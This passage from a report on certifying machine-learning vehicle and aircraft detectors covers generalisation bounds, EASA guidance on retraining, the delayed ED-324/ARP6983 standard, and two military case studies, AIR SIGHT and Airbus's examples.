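Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. For models that answer yes or no, it is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers.

This is close to what a pipeline certificate needs. The bound covers every model in the family at once, so it holds whichever one the seed produces. It also holds for a model retrained on a new dataset of the same size drawn from the same distribution.

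The bound can allow a large gap. With a VC dimension d of 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the gap could be 8.7 percentage points. A neural network's VC dimension can be at least as large as its number of weights. If d is 1 million, 5 million labeled images still leave a possible gap of 68 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 3.5 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

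A separate test set gives a much tighter limit. For a model that developers finished before testing it on m new images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_out ≤ test error + √[ln(1/δ) / 2m]

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, the added term is 1.5 points, however many weights the model has. If a unit tested 52 weekly detectors on the same images and wanted all 52 limits to hold at once, the term would rise to 2.1 points, provided that no test result influenced a later detector. But each limit uses that detector's own test error, so this bound requires testing every model. The bound that could cover untested models is too loose to use.

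Neither bound applies to shifted data. Two detectors of the same design can do equally well on trucks on roads, one by relying on the trucks' shape and the other by relying on the road. If they have the same training error, test error, number of examples and VC dimension, any formula that uses only those quantities, including both bounds, gives both detectors the same limit, although only the first will find trucks in fields.

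Developers could add a term to the bound for the difference between the old and new distributions, like the one in the Navy proposal for a self-retraining system, but that term can be large. If 30 percent of the frames in use show snow and none of the test frames did, it is at least 30 percentage points. EASA therefore treats representative data as a condition for deriving a bound, and requires the system to detect inputs unlike those it was designed for.

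### Frozen models and repeated checks

EASA does not currently accept models that keep learning in operation, and its concept paper initially excludes machine learning from the two most critical levels of airborne software. The first edition of the planned joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has the same limits and covers only supervised learning. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified".

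Developers can still retrain a model offline and submit the new version. EASA lists which objectives apply again after several kinds of change. For each kind, the table shows how many apply again out of 15 objectives on learning and 11 on implementation.

| Change | Example | Learning objectives that apply again | Implementation objectives that apply again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New location | Another airport | 12 | 10 |
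| New function | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | 15 | 11 |
| New development software | A later version of the training framework | 15 | 11 |
| New onboard computer | Different processor | 0 | 11 |
| Transfer learning | Further training for a new or adapted task | 15 | 11 |

The table has no separate row for routine retraining on last month's footage. Such retraining most resembles transfer learning, for which every objective in the table applies. All 15 learning objectives apply again even if a newer version of the training software runs the same recipe on the same data. The experiments on rounding support this seemingly strict rule.

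When an objective applies again, a team could reuse its description of the model and much of its data analysis, and automate the tests. EASA also adjusts the objectives to the risk. But these checks still apply to each new version. Under the FDA's advance approval of changes, by contrast, a manufacturer can release versions that pass agreed tests without a new application.

### Rules still in draft

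None of this is required yet, because EASA offers the 2024 concept paper only as guidance until formal rules exist. On November 10, 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

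In June 2026 the agency also published a proposed third edition of the concept paper. EASA (2026) says the new edition adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with no person present. Comments closed on August 12.

The joint standard is late. Its committee, formed in 2019, had about 1,800 comments to address after a first ballot in April 2025 and was aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting material, including worked examples, is due in June 2027.

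Even final rules would not bind armed forces directly, because EU law leaves the airworthiness of military aircraft to national authorities. But those authorities often adapt civil standards, and two groups of engineers have tried applying the civil approach to models that recognize military vehicles.

### AIR SIGHT

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, assessed AIR SIGHT, an experimental system for reconnaissance aircraft that uses the YOLOv8 detector to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The researchers, at IIIT Hyderabad in India, treated it as Level D software, whose failure would have only a minor effect on the aircraft. They kept the DO-178C process for the ordinary code and added checks on the data, the model and its users.

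Their method scores each activity out of 100 and takes a weighted average.

| Part of the process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |
| Total | 74.7 | |

The researchers class 74.7 as "moderate assurance" and conclude that AIR SIGHT meets the criteria for Level D. This is their own assessment, not an aviation authority's approval.

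Averaging lets good test results offset weak control of later changes. Monitoring after certification scored 55, but it counts for only 7 percent of the total. If it had scored zero, the total would have been 70.8, still "moderate assurance". A unit that retrains often would need a minimum score for monitoring and another for managing changes, so that high scores elsewhere couldn't offset low ones in these areas.

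Sridhar and colleagues also added random noise to the test images. The detector then had 79 percent precision and 75 percent recall, so about a fifth of its detections were wrong and it missed a quarter of the vehicles. The team calls the decline minimal but doesn't give the original figures. They assessed one trained model and did not measure how much another training run would differ.

Their recertification rules would not require a new assessment for many retrained models. A new assessment is necessary if accuracy falls below a threshold, if the data or model design changes by more than 30 percent, or if the mission or the handling of uncertain cases changes significantly. A new random seed does not by itself meet any of these conditions, and neither would adding a few images of striped trucks to a large dataset. Tests for drift often compare the overall mix of predictions, so they could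 show no drift between two detectors that label different trucks as military, as long as the totals match. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the project has no structured process for updates after certification.

### Two military examples from Airbus

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* applies a draft of the joint standard to two hypothetical systems. One is a camera system that locates aircraft during aerial refueling, and the other is a drone system that recognizes military targets in infrared images. De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, presented the paper at the 2025 German aerospace congress. They wrote sample requirements for each system and worked through the first half of the W, from data collection to verification of the trained model. They did not cover the second half,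 in which the model is installed on an aircraft's computer, and they report no test results.

Their safety ratings show a problem with using aviation rules for weapons. The refueling system received Level D, while the target recognizer received Level E, the lowest, because it only advises a human operator and its errors don't endanger the aircraft. DO-178C sets no objectives at Level E. A detector that mistakes a family's car for a military truck may therefore undergo fewer checks than one that misjudges the position of a refueling aircraft. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend using the full learning process anyway, to make the system more effective. A military authority would need a separate scale for harm to people on the ground.

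Under the sample requirements for the target recognizer, snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities must each make up 20 percent of the main datasets. Decoys must appear in 10 percent of the images, and in 40 percent for a separate robustness test. Equal shares ensure that no setting is missing, but they don't match the conditions in a particular campaign. If a test limits the overall error to 5 percent, the error in snow could still be 25 percent, because snow makes up only a fifth of the images. To prevent this, the authority would need a separate limit for each setting.

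De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the process suits military systems but depends on information that may be secret or soon out of date. A customer may not tell the developer where the system will operate, so the developer may train and test it for the wrong conditions. An enemy can also introduce new decoys or jam the infrared sensor. The engineers recommend frequent updates but warn that each offline update could require a new certification or qualification. They suggest adjusting the standard because military models may need updates more often than civil ones, but do not specify which checks a faster process could shorten or omit.
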